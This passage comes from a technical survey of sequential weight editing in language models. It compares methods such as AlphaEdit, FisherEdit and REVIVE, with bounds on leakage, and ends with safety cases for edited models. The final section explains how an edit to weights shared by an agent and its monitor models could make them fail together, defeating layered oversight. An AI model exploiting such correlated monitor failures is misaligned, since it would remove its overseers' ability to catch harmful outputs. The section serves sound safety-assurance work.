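| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 212 |
| Weight norm, layer 8 | 191 | 214 |

The layer norms were still growing after 10,000 edits, so the theorem's fixed ceiling, if it exists, was not yet visible. In layer 4, the squared norm rose by about 1,200 to 2,400 with every thousand edits. Mutually orthogonal updates would produce a roughly steady rise in the squared norm, so over this range the norm looked more like √N than a constant.

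### Edits that pass alone and fail together

A test by Golnari and Sanei (2026), in *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?*, shows why checking each edit separately is not enough. Their edits rearrange a layer's hidden states so that words from the same category lie closer together, and are not meant to change facts. A language model or a fixed rule chose the rearrangements, which Golnari and Sanei then wrote into the feed-forward weights, a step they call "weight baking".

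Each edit had to keep the KL divergence from the original model at or below 0.05 nats per token, raise perplexity by no more than 2%, and change the weight matrix by no more than 10% of its norm. In the normal procedure, Golnari and Sanei edited one layer at a time and tested each new edit on the model that already contained the earlier ones. In a parallel version, they designed and tested every edit on the original model, summed all the weight changes, and evaluated the result once.

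Each edit in the parallel version had stayed within the limits when tested alone, with the change applied to the layer's output before it was written into the weights. When the language model had chosen the edits, the combined KL was 7.7 to 14.6 times as high as in the sequential version, and perplexity on new text rose by more than 100%, compared with less than 10%. The edits from the fixed rule did worse, with a KL of several nats per token and a fall of 20 to 26 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

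Part of the increase could come from the effects of individual edits adding up. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with more layers of the two, has 28, so 28 edits at the limit of 0.05 nats could reach 1.4 nats without amplifying one another. The actual increase was larger, at several nats. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the logit change, so N aligned edits can multiply it by N² instead of N. Golnari and Sanei attribute the failure to upstream edits, which changed the inputs that later edits had been designed for.

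Sequential editing is safer here, while joint editing is safer for MEMIT, but in both cases the safer method takes the other edits into account. MEMIT's joint solution balances all the requests at once, whereas the parallel version here adds separate solutions together. The experiment covers 12 parallel runs on two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual edits.

### How well each cause is established

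| Proposed cause | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap makes the accumulated update grow faster | An exact formula for the norm of a sum | Proved, for the weights |
| New updates ignore earlier edits | Adding the earlier keys to the update rule delayed collapse from hundreds of edits to thousands | Shown by intervention; growth limits proved under conditions |
| The accumulated update becomes too large | Clipping or penalising it preserved abilities | Shown by intervention, though many other properties changed too |
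| Output changes interfere | DeltaEdit outperformed AlphaEdit with the same formula for the rows | Shown by intervention in two models |
| Edits designed separately interact across layers | The parallel version of weight baking failed | Shown by intervention, but not for factual edits |
| Rounding errors accumulate | Algebraically identical programs gave different results | Shown by intervention |
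| The condition number rises | It rose as abilities declined | Correlational |
| Edited layers dominate the hidden state | Their share of the output norms rose with editing | Correlational |
| Dominant singular directions rotate | Zhang and colleagues protected them and preserved abilities, but this also limited weight growth | Correlational |

An experimenter could separate the effect of the condition number κ from that of the update's size by constructing several versions of S with equal norms and equal average effects on ordinary keys, but different effects on κ. If the versions that raise κ most also do the most damage, κ matters in its own right. If not, it would be better to monitor an edited model by tracking Sk on a fixed sample of keys, which directly measures the change in the layer's output.

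## Constraining edits to limit their side effects

An editor can build limits on side effects into the calculation of ΔW. Some limits preserve properties of the weights and others restrict the change in the edited layer's output. Among the methods below, only FisherEdit penalises an estimate of the change in the model's predictions, and this penalty does not guarantee how the model will behave.

### Projecting edits away from protected keys

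The best-known constraint is null-space projection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys that an edit should leave alone, in practice from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then look for a matrix P that sends all these keys to zero. If PK₀ = 0, any update of the form ΔW = MP satisfies

(W + MP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output for every protected key stays exactly the same, however large M is. The guarantee concerns the outputs of one layer. It carries over to the model's answers only if every token in a prompt has a protected key, because attention can bring in changes from other tokens.

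To build P, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and use those with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix Û. The product P = ÛÛᵀ keeps the part of a key along these unused directions and removes the rest. They use K₀K₀ᵀ because it has the same null space as K₀ and is much smaller.

With K₁ for the new keys, R for the requested changes and K_p for the keys of earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimises

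‖MPK₁ − R‖_F² + ‖MPK_p‖_F² + λ‖MP‖_F²

The first term fits the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small. The solution is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

For a single first edit this reduces to

ΔW = r(Pk∗)ᵀ / (λ + ‖Pk∗‖²)

The edit therefore achieves the fraction ‖Pk∗‖²/(λ + ‖Pk∗‖²) of the requested change r. If k∗ lies almost entirely in protected directions, Pk∗ is close to zero and the edit fails. *AlphaEdit+*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, identifies a related weakness in AlphaEdit, which struggles when new knowledge conflicts with the knowledge it protects. Their version relaxes the constraint in such cases.

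In the running example, W = diag(3, 1), C = diag(1, 0.25), k∗ = (1, 1) and r = (0, 1). Suppose the editor protects the first input coordinate, so that P = diag(0, 1), and sets λ = 0. The update then has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It leaves the output for the key (1, 0) unchanged, whereas ROME's edit moves it by 0.2. Projection prevents any change in the protected directions but allows more change in the others. Here the average squared change over ordinary keys is 0.25, compared with 0.2 for ROME's edit, which has the smallest possible average among edits that deliver the full request.

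Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT in the 2,000-edit test that Suresh and Hariharan later reproduced. On Llama-3-8B, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of edits with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT, and the neighbourhood scores were 67.9% and 51.6%. AlphaEdit's advantage was smaller on GPT-J, where 98.6% of MEMIT's edits succeeded and the neighbourhood scores were 75.5% with AlphaEdit and 63.6% with MEMIT. Even with AlphaEdit, editing lowered Llama's neighbourhood score by more than 20 points, so protecting a reference sample does not fully protect the facts closest to an edit.

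### Why the projection leaks

The exact guarantee needs input directions that no reference key uses. *BetaEdit* points out that K₀K₀ᵀ normally has full rank, so there are none. The exact P would then be the zero matrix, and no edit would be possible. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely zero, and in practice they treat any below 10⁻² as zero. Protected keys therefore keep small components in the retained directions. Edits act on those components, and the resulting change in the protected outputs is called leakage.

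The eigenvalue cut-off τ gives a bound on leakage. For S, the sum of all updates so far, the average squared change over the reference keys is tr(SCSᵀ) = Σⱼ cⱼ‖Seⱼ‖², where eⱼ and cⱼ are again the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. If every update used the same P, then Seⱼ = 0 along each protected direction. Only retained directions contribute, and each of those has cⱼ ≤ τ. Since the sum of ‖Seⱼ‖² over all directions is ‖S‖_F²,

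average squared leakage ≤ τ‖S‖_F²

In the running example, the retained direction has eigenvalue 0.25 and the update has norm 1, so with τ = 0.25 the bound is 0.25, which equals the true value.

Projection also needs a limit on the total update, because the leakage bound grows in proportion to the update's norm. With τ = 0.02, a total norm of 10 allows a root-mean-square leakage of √0.02 × 10 ≈ 1.4, and a total norm of 100 allows 14. Those were the totals for 10,000 edits of norm 0.1 with average cosines of 0 and 0.01, respectively, so a slight overlap between updates raises the permitted leakage tenfold.

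An editor should check whether thresholds apply to the sum K₀K₀ᵀ or to the average C before comparing them. For 100,000 keys, a cut-off of 0.01 on the sum is equivalent to a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ on the average.

*BetaEdit* measured leakage as ‖SK₀‖_F over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. Leakage grew steadily with AlphaEdit and often exceeded MEMIT's, although MEMIT uses no projection. This can happen because MEMIT directly penalises changes to the reference keys, whereas AlphaEdit omits that penalty on the assumption that the projection makes it unnecessary.

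BetaEdit restores the penalty inside the projected problem. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix that defines P, and recomputes P every 1,000 edits. (Once P changes, S no longer lies in one fixed set of retained directions. The leakage bound then has to add up the norms of the updates made under each version of P.)

After 5,000 CounterFact edits applied one at a time with the full method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked the new answer first for 89.0% of edits and scored 59.0 on MMLU. Removing either the leakage penalty or the earlier keys in P reduced edit success to zero and MMLU to 10.0. With the full method, edit success was still 73.2% and MMLU 57.4 after 10,000 edits. Removing either part made little difference on GPT-J, where edit success after 5,000 edits was between 95.9% and 96.6% for all three versions of the method. GPT-J's MMLU score was close to chance throughout,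 so it can't show whether the edits preserved the model's abilities.

The strength of the penalty also matters. Llama collapsed within 5,000 edits with penalty weights of 0 and 10, while a penalty weight of 10,000 preserved unrelated answers but made the edits less successful. Protecting earlier keys does more than regularise the model. Replacing the earlier keys in MEMIT's formula with keys from random subjects made the model's weights grow less than in ordinary MEMIT, but it also reduced editing success.

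Protecting earlier edits works best when their keys differ. When the key came from the subject's last token, 95.6% of edits on Llama succeeded after 2,000 edits. When it came from the last token of the whole prompt, often a common word such as "is", 54.7% succeeded after 300 edits and none did after 2,000. Repeated edits about one subject will probably cause similar trouble.

### How much the projection contributes

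BetaEdit's results suggest that AlphaEdit's projection is too weak on its own. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked in *FisherEdit* whether the projection has any useful effect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 input directions had eigenvalues above the default cut-off. The projector removed only those directions, so it was almost the identity matrix.

A projector close to the identity could still be important, because it removes the directions that ordinary keys use most. A better test is to run AlphaEdit without the projection. Over most of the range of λ, this barely changed the efficacy, generalisation and neighbourhood scores. But those scores come from prompts related to the edits, so they do not show whether the projection protects ordinary text or skills such as programming.

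The regularisation strength λ had a much larger effect because it limits how large a single edit can be. The norm of an edit is ‖r‖x/(λ + x²), where x = ‖Pk∗‖, and it reaches its maximum of ‖r‖/(2√λ) at x = √λ. The norm can therefore be at most half of ‖r‖ when λ = 1, but up to 158 times ‖r‖ when λ = 10⁻⁵. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the updates at λ = 10⁻⁵ grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the model collapsed. At λ = 10⁻⁴ the updates had large temporary spikes, and from 10⁻³ upwards they stayed bounded.

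Once λ is large enough for stability, its exact value matters much less. Raising it from 10⁻³ to 1 changed the average of the three scores by 0.81 points on Llama, 1.08 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.41 on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. These runs had 1,000 edits, and longer edit sequences may need stronger regularisation.

Lowering the cut-off τ makes the projection delete more directions. On Llama this raised the neighbourhood score but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation, because the deleted directions also contained part of the keys being edited. The leakage bound implies the same trade-off, since a smaller τ reduces leakage for a given ‖S‖_F but shrinks Pk∗. The editor must then accept a weaker edit or reduce λ and allow a larger update.

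BetaEdit's and FisherEdit's findings are compatible because an approximate projection leaves leakage proportional to the size of the update. A method that controls the update's size can therefore do well with a weak projection, while a method that doesn't will fail despite the projection. This would also explain why AlphaEdit's protection wore off after about 5,000 edits in Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction.

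### Penalising changes to sensitive weights

FisherEdit drops the projection and charges more for changing weights to which the model's predictions are sensitive. For a small update, the average KL divergence from the original model is approximately

½ uᵀFu

where u lists all the entries of ΔW, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the output probabilities respond to each pair of weights. F is far too large to store, since it has a row and a column for every single weight. Yang and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which gives the penalty

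λ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(ΔWᵢⱼ)²

They estimate each Fᵢⱼ as the average squared gradient of the loss over 1,000 MMLU questions.

This constraint is the most closely tied to the model's behaviour, but it relies on several approximations. The formula is local, so it can be wrong for large updates, and it applies only to prompts like those in the calibration set. The diagonal approximation also ignores interactions between weights. If n weights push one logit the same way and each changes by δ, their joint effect on the KL grows as n²δ², but the diagonal formula gives only nδ². An edit has to change many weights together to change an answer, so this error could be large on prompts whose keys resemble k∗.

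FisherEdit's updates are also not low-rank in general. For a single first edit, row i of the solution is

rᵢ(Dᵢ⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (λ + k∗ᵀDᵢ⁻¹k∗)

where Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix made from row i of the Fisher values. Each row weights the entries of the key differently, so the rows are usually not multiples of one another. The bounds on ΔWk still apply, but anyone who relies on a rank-one update for storage or analysis loses that property.

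After about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, the average of efficacy, generalisation and neighbourhood scores was:

| Model | AlphaEdit | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 82.7 | 84.1 |

The most informative control replaced every Fisher value with 1. This left a plain penalty on the size of the update and protection for earlier edits, with no projection and no information about ordinary text. The control scored 87.7 on Llama, the same as AlphaEdit.

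Adding the Fisher values raised the neighbourhood score from 72.2% to 75.7% in that comparison. FisherEdit's benefit over AlphaEdit is less certain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with three different orders of edits, the neighbourhood scores were 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit, and FisherEdit's remaining advantage was in generalising to paraphrases. On broader tests, AlphaEdit's scores fell noticeably on programming and hard science questions, while FisherEdit's stayed stable. FisherEdit's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.

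FisherEdit also took only 18 minutes to set up on one graphics card, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's covariance matrices and projectors. Each batch of 100 edits then took 213 seconds with FisherEdit and 196 seconds with AlphaEdit.

### Choosing the text to protect

Every method that uses a key covariance protects the kind of text from which the editor estimated it. Suppose the covariance in real use is C_use, and let δ be the spectral norm of C_use − C. The average squared change in real use exceeds tr(SCSᵀ) by at most δ‖S‖_F², so for a fixed projection it is at most

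(τ + δ)‖S‖_F²

In the running example with C_use = diag(1, 1), δ is 0.75. The bound for the projected edit rises from 0.25 to 1 and again equals the true value. A stricter cut-off cannot correct for a large δ, because the projection is computed without information about which of the retained directions matter.

In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of text matters. They prove that the difference between two covariances is at most 2M² times the total variation distance between the two sources of text, where M is the length of the longest key. That distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the sources never produce the same text, so the bound is probably vacuous for Wikipedia and computer code. Measuring δ on a sample of real prompts would be more useful.

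Their experiments compared covariances from Wikipedia, the mixture of text used to pretrain OLMo-2, and text generated by the model itself. For the generated text, they started each of 100,000 samples from one random token and let the model continue for up to 256 more. The random token prevents repetition. When they used the usual beginning-of-text marker instead, over half the samples opened with the same piece of chat formatting.

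After 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct in one batch, the scores were:

| Source of the covariance | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 59.2% | 77.3% |
| Wikipedia | 82.9% | 44.3% | 52.7% | 35.1% |
| Pretraining mixture | 78.7% | 38.3% | 55.1% | 48.5% |
| The model's own text | 76.7% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 48.3% |

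The pretraining mixture and the model's own text protected mathematics much better than Wikipedia did, but they also weakened the edits. Some of the protection may therefore come from a stronger penalty overall. The same λ penalises an update more if the new covariance has larger eigenvalues, and the same τ can protect more directions. Comparing the covariances at equal editing success would separate the effect of the text from that of the penalty's strength.

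The evidence on OLMo-2 is weaker for programming. The score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was 14.0% with the usual Wikipedia sample and 23.8% with the pretraining mixture. But it was also 23.2% with a different copy of Wikipedia, so code in the mixture cannot explain most of the gain. After 1,000 edits, the usual Wikipedia sample had given the best HumanEval score.

The effect was largest for AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 edits in one batch, accuracy was 79.9% with the covariance estimated from the model's own text and 10.9% with the covariance estimated from Wikipedia. After 5,000 sequential edits, accuracy was 56.6% and 0.2%, respectively. General-knowledge scores stayed near their original level with both covariances, so an evaluation limited to factual questions would not have shown the loss.

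Generating the text takes about two hours, and computing the covariance takes another 15 minutes. The method cannot protect abilities that the model rarely displays unprompted. An editor who knows how people use the model could add real prompts to the generated text.

### Limiting the total update

In both leakage bounds, the squared norm of S multiplies everything else. The norm penalty and early stopping from Gupta and colleagues' experiments together form an editor called ENCORE. Charging μ‖ΔW‖_F² for each update changes MEMIT's formula to

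ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + μI)⁻¹

Every eigenvalue of the matrix being inverted is now at least μ, so updates are no longer very large in directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

A penalty on each update still lets many small updates add up to a large change. Penalizing the total change with μ‖S + ΔW‖_F² also replaces RK₁ᵀ in the formula with RK₁ᵀ − μS, which pulls the weights back towards their original values. This would erase earlier edits unless the objective also protected their keys. Both penalties limit changes to the weights and, because ‖Sk‖ ≤ ‖S‖_F‖k‖, they also limit changes to the layer's outputs, including for kinds of text that the editor never sampled.

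Early stopping helped AlphaEdit as well as MEMIT. It raised AlphaEdit's success on Llama-3-8B from 72.7% to 88.4% after 10,000 edits and reduced the time per edit from 9.4 to 3.4 seconds. The neighbourhood score rose only from 52.9% to 56.5%, still close to chance. ENCORE's claim to reach 10,000 edits without losing performance refers to six general language tasks, so it does not show that the edits left neighbouring facts intact.

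LyapLock instead sets a budget for the whole sequence, using a technique from queueing theory. Let eₜ be the disturbance to protected outputs after edit t, and let D be the average disturbance the editor will accept. The method keeps a running debt

Zₜ₊₁ = max(0, Zₜ + eₜ − D), starting from Z₁ = 0

and gives preservation more weight when the debt is high. Adding up the inequality Zₜ₊₁ ≥ Zₜ + eₜ − D over T edits gives

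(e₁ + … + e_T)/T ≤ D + Z_{T+1}/T

So if the debt grows more slowly than the number of edits, the long-run average approaches D or less. This guarantee applies only to layer outputs, and only on average over time, so a single edit can exceed the budget. eₜ should measure the total change from the original model. If it measured only the new change from each edit, every edit could fit within the budget while the total grew without limit.

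UltraEdit controls the scale of its updates by normalising the hidden states and gradients from which it computes them. It revises the means and standard deviations used for normalisation as edits arrive. Normalisation prevents an edit from producing a huge update merely because its raw inputs are large, but it does not protect any particular key or bound S.

Running statistics can also change too slowly. If all edits count equally, the latest 100 of 10,000 edits make up only 1% of the statistics. If the hidden states doubled in size for those 100 edits, the running mean would rise by only about 1%, and the normalised inputs would be almost twice as large as intended.

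Tests of UltraEdit have given conflicting results. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, 1,000 UltraEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 52.4% efficacy and a neighbourhood score of 46.8%, both close to chance. Yet Jeong and colleagues found that a model with 3,000 UltraEdit edits kept nearly all its benchmark performance. Different settings may explain the conflict, so anyone considering the method should test it on their own model.

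### Preserving the spectrum of the weights

REVIVE, the filter that Zhang and colleagues designed, protects the dominant singular directions of W. It can be added to any editor because it works on the finished update. It writes ΔW as a combination of the matrices uᵢvⱼᵀ, with coefficients αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ. It then finds the smallest number m of leading singular values that make up a chosen share of their total, and sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i ≤ m or j ≤ m. In matrix form,

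ΔW_safe = (I − U_mU_mᵀ) ΔW (I − V_mV_mᵀ)

where U_m and V_m hold the leading output and input directions.

Since ΔW_safe sends each protected vᵢ to zero, (W + ΔW_safe)vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, as before. The same holds on the output side, so any number of filtered edits leaves the protected singular values and vectors unchanged. But they may not remain the dominant ones, because a large enough accumulated update can introduce a direction with a larger singular value. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the update's norm is also controlled.

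The guarantee applies to the weights, so the layer's output can still change for an ordinary key, which usually has components outside V_m. The filter can also remove part of the requested change. In the running example, protecting the first singular direction reduces ROME's update from rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) to rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.8), so the edit achieves four-fifths of r. If the request had been to change the first output coordinate, the filter would have removed the edit entirely.

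An editor can spare sensitive output directions only by changing the target value or leaving the edit incomplete. Kwon and colleagues prove that if an edit must deliver r exactly, giving some output directions more weight in the penalty does not change the best update. For a single fact, this follows from the earlier proof that ROME's edit is the minimiser, because the weights only multiply a cross term that is already zero.

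Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000 edits in 100 rounds. On zsRE, MEMIT with the REVIVE filter reached 83.5% efficacy on Llama-3-8B, while unfiltered MEMIT deteriorated rapidly. They also tested sequences of up to 20,000 edits. The filter lowered the neighbourhood score of one editor, NSE, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original score was high because many of NSE's edits had failed. The filter needs one singular value decomposition per edited matrix, plus some matrix multiplications for each update.

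*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* goes further and preserves every singular value by multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix Q instead of adding an update. Preserving the singular values alone does not protect the outputs, as the example of −I showed.

When Q multiplies W from the left, finding the rotation that best fits a set of target outputs is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If X holds the current outputs and V the desired ones, the solution is Q = ABᵀ, where A and B contain the left and right singular vectors of VXᵀ. But a rotation cannot change the length of an output, so it generally cannot produce r exactly. In the running example, the current output (3, 1) has length 3.16 and the target (3, 2) has length 3.61. Rotating the output by 15 degrees to align it with the target gives (2.63, 1.75), and the same rotation moves every other output too.

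| Edit in the running example | Output at k∗ (target: (3, 2)) | Change at key (1, 0) | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (3, 2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Projection that protects the first input coordinate | (3, 2) | 0 | 0.25 |
| ROME with REVIVE's filter | (3, 1.8) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | (2.63, 1.75) | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The rotation preserves the spectrum exactly but disturbs ordinary outputs the most. A practical method would include ordinary keys when fitting Q, which would reduce the disturbance, though it would also weaken the edit.

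### Choosing a constraint

For a single edit, ROME's formula gives the smallest average change, so the choice of reference text and target value matters more than an extra constraint. For a long sequence of edits, the evidence best supports combining protection for the keys of earlier edits with a limit on the size of the updates. Projection can then be added if there are specific keys to protect. Papers test different models with different batch sizes, so their scores do not reliably rank the methods overall.

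An editor can run most of the checks in the last column after every batch. They should measure leakage on a fresh sample of keys that were not used to compute the constraint.

| Constraint | What it guarantees | When to choose it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection (AlphaEdit) | Layer outputs: exact only for keys that P sends to zero, otherwise at most τ‖S‖_F² on average | Specific keys need protection and the sequence is short | Leakage on fresh keys grows, or edits with a small ‖Pk∗‖ fail |
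| Projection with a leakage penalty and protected history (BetaEdit) | Layer outputs: approximate protection of ordinary and earlier keys | Thousands of edits about different subjects | Earlier edits fail, especially those with similar keys |
| Fisher-weighted penalty (FisherEdit) | Behaviour: no guarantee, only a local estimate of the KL | Representative calibration prompts are available and the update need not be low-rank | The measured KL is well above ½ΣFᵢⱼ(ΔWᵢⱼ)² |
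| Covariance from the model's own text (Moir) | Nothing by itself; it changes what other constraints protect | The model must keep skills that Wikipedia barely covers | Mathematics or programming declines while factual scores hold |
| Norm penalty and early stopping (ENCORE) | Weights: the penalty discourages growth but sets no fixed ceiling | Any long sequence, usually alongside another constraint | ‖S‖_F speeds up, or new answers no longer rank first |
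| Long-run budget (LyapLock) | Layer outputs: average disturbance over time, if the debt grows slowly enough | A steady stream of edits with an agreed tolerance | The debt grows in proportion to the number of edits |
| Spectral filter (REVIVE) | Weights: protected singular directions stay exact | Adding protection to an existing editor | The filter removes much of each request, or a new direction overtakes the protected ones |
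| Orthogonal multiplication | Weights: all singular values stay exact | The norm and condition number must not change | Outputs for ordinary keys move although the spectrum does not |
| Running normalisation (UltraEdit) | None for protected keys; it steadies the scale of each update | Fast updates, after testing on the same model | Recent normalised inputs no longer have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 |

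## What a safety case can claim about an edited model

The person who decides whether an edited model is fit for use often did not make the edit. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

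### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects their evidence to a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework that went straight from evidence to the claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. Someone who edits a model's weights would make the same mistake by presenting a small ‖ΔW‖_F as proof that the model is still safe. The missing argument would have to connect the norm to the layer's output, the output to the logits, and the logits to the model's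 behaviour.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides building a safety case into six steps. Developers define the whole system and the decision to be made, list the unacceptable outcomes, justify their assumptions about the setting, split the system into subsystems, assess each subsystem alone, and then assess how the subsystems interact. The case should show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed deployment window is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The same steps work for smaller harms.

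For an edited model, the natural claim is a comparison with the original. If the original already has an accepted safety case, the editor can use the inequality

failure rate after editing ≤ failure rate before editing + rate of new failures

where a new failure is an unacceptable reply to a prompt that the original model answered acceptably. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems are compared with baselines that nobody ever certified. If the original model was unsafe, a low rate of new failures shows only that the edit added little harm.

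Feakins and colleagues also object to writing the safety case after development, which can turn it into "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and passing a final test is only part of the case. For an edit, the record should begin with the reason for changing the weights, since adding the correct fact to the prompt might have been enough. It should also include the constraint the editor chose and the limits they set before seeing any results.

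### Why an edit can invalidate an earlier case

Traditional safety cases assume that the approved system stays the same. Lee and colleagues note that this assumption often fails for AI applications, because the underlying model's supplier may update it without telling the application's owner. A weight edit also changes the approved system, so whoever makes the edit has to work out which parts of the old safety case still hold.

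Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety argument, which an edit affects differently. An inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause serious harm, will probably still hold after an edit that corrects one name. A control argument, which relies on restrictions such as a filter on the model's replies, holds if those restrictions still work on the edited model. A trustworthiness argument, which holds that the model behaves well although it could do harm, is the most vulnerable, because its evidence consists of behavioural tests on the old weights. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems, which would have to assess the edited model.

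Edits can also undermine protection that depends on several models checking one another. Suppose an agent and two monitoring models each fail in 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a million. But if all three are copies of the same model, an edit to their shared weights could make them fail on the same prompts, raising the joint failure rate to as much as 1%.

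Evidence that an edit is acceptable for closely monitored staff use would not justify releasing the edited model to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for each stage of use: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release.

### Four grades of claim

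| Claim | Strength and scope | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited layer gives the same output for listed keys | Provable, for one layer | The saved weight difference multiplied by every listed key | Rounding, or a change that gives the same prompts different keys |
| The top answers to listed prompts stay the same | Directly checked, for the whole model | Outputs from both models under fixed settings | A new wording, system prompt or decoding method |
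| New failures affect less than a stated share of prompts | Statistical, for unseen prompts from a stated source | An independent random sample and a definition of failure set in advance | Different prompts in real use, reused tests or missed failures |
| The operator retests or rolls back when the total change passes a limit | A commitment about future edits | Monitoring records and a rehearsed rollback | Damage that the monitoring misses or detects too late |

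Exact equality at one layer means that ΔWk = 0 for every listed key. Algebra can prove this for the calculated ΔW, but the operator runs the saved weights, which are rounded. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values differ by about 0.4% to 0.8%. If an edit changes a weight by less than about 0.2%, the change disappears when the editor saves the model. Rounding distorts larger changes too, so the difference between the saved original and edited matrices is usually not exactly low-rank, and multiplying it by the listed keys usually does not give exactly zero. The editor should compute that product from the saved matrices and claim equality only within a stated tolerance.

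Comparing top answers has a similar problem, because the same model can give different replies on different runs. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran one model twice on two safety benchmarks, always choosing the top-scoring token. Only 63% of the replies on one benchmark and 55% on the other matched exactly between runs. The editor should therefore compare the original model with itself before comparing it with the edited one. The 2ε margin rule applies here too, with ε as the largest logit change between repeated runs.

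Andric's certificates are a useful template for claims about listed prompts, because anyone can rerun them. Readers should still check what share of tokens must have an error within tolerance for a block to pass. Andric typically requires 94%, so a certified block can exceed the tolerance on the other 6%.

### Working through a statistical claim

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its customers and edits the model to give the name of its new chief executive. The company wants to claim that the edit causes few new failures. Before testing, it defines a failure as a reply that is false, unsafe or unusable. It then draws 3,000 prompts at random from recent use, at most one per customer, and runs the original and edited models on them. Reviewers find no new failures.

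If the true rate of new failures were p, the probability of seeing none in n independent prompts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no new failures in a sample of 3,000, the upper limit on the rate of new failures is about 0.1%. One new failure would have raised it to 0.16%, and two to 0.21%. The 95% refers to the reliability of the method. If the true rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no new failures in a sample of this size would be less than 5%.

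At a million replies a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would allow 1,000 failures a day. To support a limit of one in a million, the company would need to test about three million prompts without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. In one test, Latif and colleagues generated eight replies to each of 200 prompts. If a test like that found no failures in 1,600 replies, the formula would give a limit of 0.19%. But if failure depended entirely on the prompt, the test would contain only 200 independent observations and the limit would be 1.5%. Generating more replies to each prompt reduces the randomness from sampling, but not the variation between prompts.

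An overall limit can also hide a much higher failure rate in a small group. If 1% of the customers write in Hindi, a sample of 3,000 prompts contains about 30 in Hindi. Even if none of those fail, the limit on the Hindi failure rate is 9.5%.

Reviewers may also miss failures, and if they catch only half, the true limit doubles to 0.2%. Results from automated judges can differ by more than a factor of two. On the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, GPT-5.5's failure rate was 3.4% under the judge that Latif and colleagues used for their main audit and 17.0% under the benchmark's own judge. The two judges followed different rules, so the safety case has to state which definition of failure it uses.

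Testing several edits and keeping one that passes weakens the result further. Suppose the company tries 20 edits, each with a true failure rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one edit passes is 64%. Testing each edit on about 6,000 prompts would reduce that chance to 5%. Using the same test set throughout development causes a similar problem. Latif and colleagues had checked earlier versions of their method on the 200 prompts in their final test, and they call for confirmation on new prompts.

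### Rare behaviours

As mentioned earlier, a limit on the KL divergence of whole replies gives little protection against behaviours that the original model hardly ever shows. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply with probability p, and the edited model gives it with probability q. Sorting all replies into "harmful" and "other" cannot increase the KL, so a KL of 0.05 implies

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.05

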